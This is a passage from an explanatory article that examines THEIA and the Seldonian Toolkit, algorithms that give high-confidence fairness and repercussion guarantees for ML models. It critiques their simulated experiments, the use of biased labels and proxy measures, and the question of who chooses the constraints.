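A footnote in the paper gives about 1.5% instead of 3.1%. About 1,000 people make up 0.4% of the loan data. When all 500 trials return a model and none fails, the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, far less than the permitted 10%.

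With few records, THEIA was about 90% accurate on the foster-care data, slightly below the other methods, and it matched them with more records. The researchers had also required at least 75% accuracy. None of the other methods reliably satisfied both limits on repercussions. These methods included logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and quasi-Seldonian algorithms with ordinary fairness constraints.

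The personal details in these experiments are real, but the repercussions are simulated. In the foster-care experiment, the formula for one racial group is

R = −(α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise with a mean of 2),

where the prediction is 1 for a job and 0 for no job. The other group has noise with a different mean and spread. The idea is that young people whom the model expects to find work are more likely to receive financial aid. THEIA doesn't have access to the formula.

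The test is narrower than it appears because the formula reduces the constraint to a minimum positive rate for each racial group. The noise has the same average whichever model is in use, so for any α above zero, a group's repercussions are no worse only if the new model predicts a job for that group at least as often as the old one did. The other methods were enforcing different constraints, such as equal error rates, so their failures are unsurprising. A user who knew the formula could have written the minimum as an ordinary constraint string, but the experiment does show that THEIA can find suitable models without being given the formula.

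Weber and colleagues varied α, the influence of predictions on repercussions, from 0 to 1. As α decreased, THEIA returned fewer models, and accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Given enough data, THEIA still returned some models for every α above zero. At α = 0, no model can change anyone's outcome, and THEIA can't distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones with confidence.

The loan experiment was harder because the relationship between decisions and repercussions changed after the old model's data had been collected. THEIA's models still met both limits. This is encouraging for the kind of change the researchers simulated, but the proof doesn't cover it, and they leave relationships that change over time to future work.

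THEIA's code was not public when the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, but Weber and colleagues expected to release a library within months. Users might be able to roughly approximate THEIA with the Engine's reinforcement learning mode by treating each loan as a one-step episode, with prediction accuracy as the main reward and the repercussion as a second reward.

### A correct test of the wrong thing

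Even if the population and the effects of decisions stay the same, the constraint may rely on records that reflect past unfair treatment. Suppose 100 women would have repaid their loans on the terms that the bank gave men, but the bank charged them more and 20 defaulted, so its records show only 80 who repaid. The bank's model approves 72 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20. Its recorded true positive rate for women is 90%, the same as for men, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Yet it approves only 74 of the 100 women who would have repaid on the men's terms.

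A safety test can't detect bias in the labels, because the safety data contain the same bias. More records would only narrow the interval around 90%. A constraint on approval rates doesn't depend on the biased labels, but the model still learns from them which women to approve.

Limiting a model's repercussions still leaves the problem of choosing how to measure them. Weber and colleagues use sentiment scores as a proxy for political polarisation, and they discuss earlier work that uses credit scores as a proxy for financial well-being. THEIA would count a rising credit score as a good result even if the person were skipping meals to make their payments.

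### Who should choose the constraint?

Hoag and colleagues answer that the choice belongs to domain experts, for whom they built the graphical interface. In their view, one root cause of harmful software is that the people who understand the harm don't write the code. The Seldonian Toolkit's loan tutorial warns that its own fairness definitions "may not be the correct ones to use in reality".

A good argument for this answer is that a lending officer may know that the bank used to charge women more, which a programmer could not learn from the data file. The officer could then reject equal opportunity as a constraint or ask for better labels. But the officer works for the bank and may have set the old terms. Expertise in lending doesn't make someone a neutral judge of what the bank owes its applicants, and the applicants have no part in the procedure.

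There is little available evidence on how domain experts use the toolkit. Hoag and colleagues report that six groups of graduate students, all in computer science, were applying it to different problems and giving feedback. The toolkit's home page also differs from the paper in describing the choice as something the software makes easier for data scientists.

In a useful study, researchers would ask lending officers to write a fairness constraint, then show them the decisions of several models, some of which satisfy it. If the officers preferred a model that violated their constraint, the constraint would not express what they meant by fairness. Hoag and colleagues report no such test.
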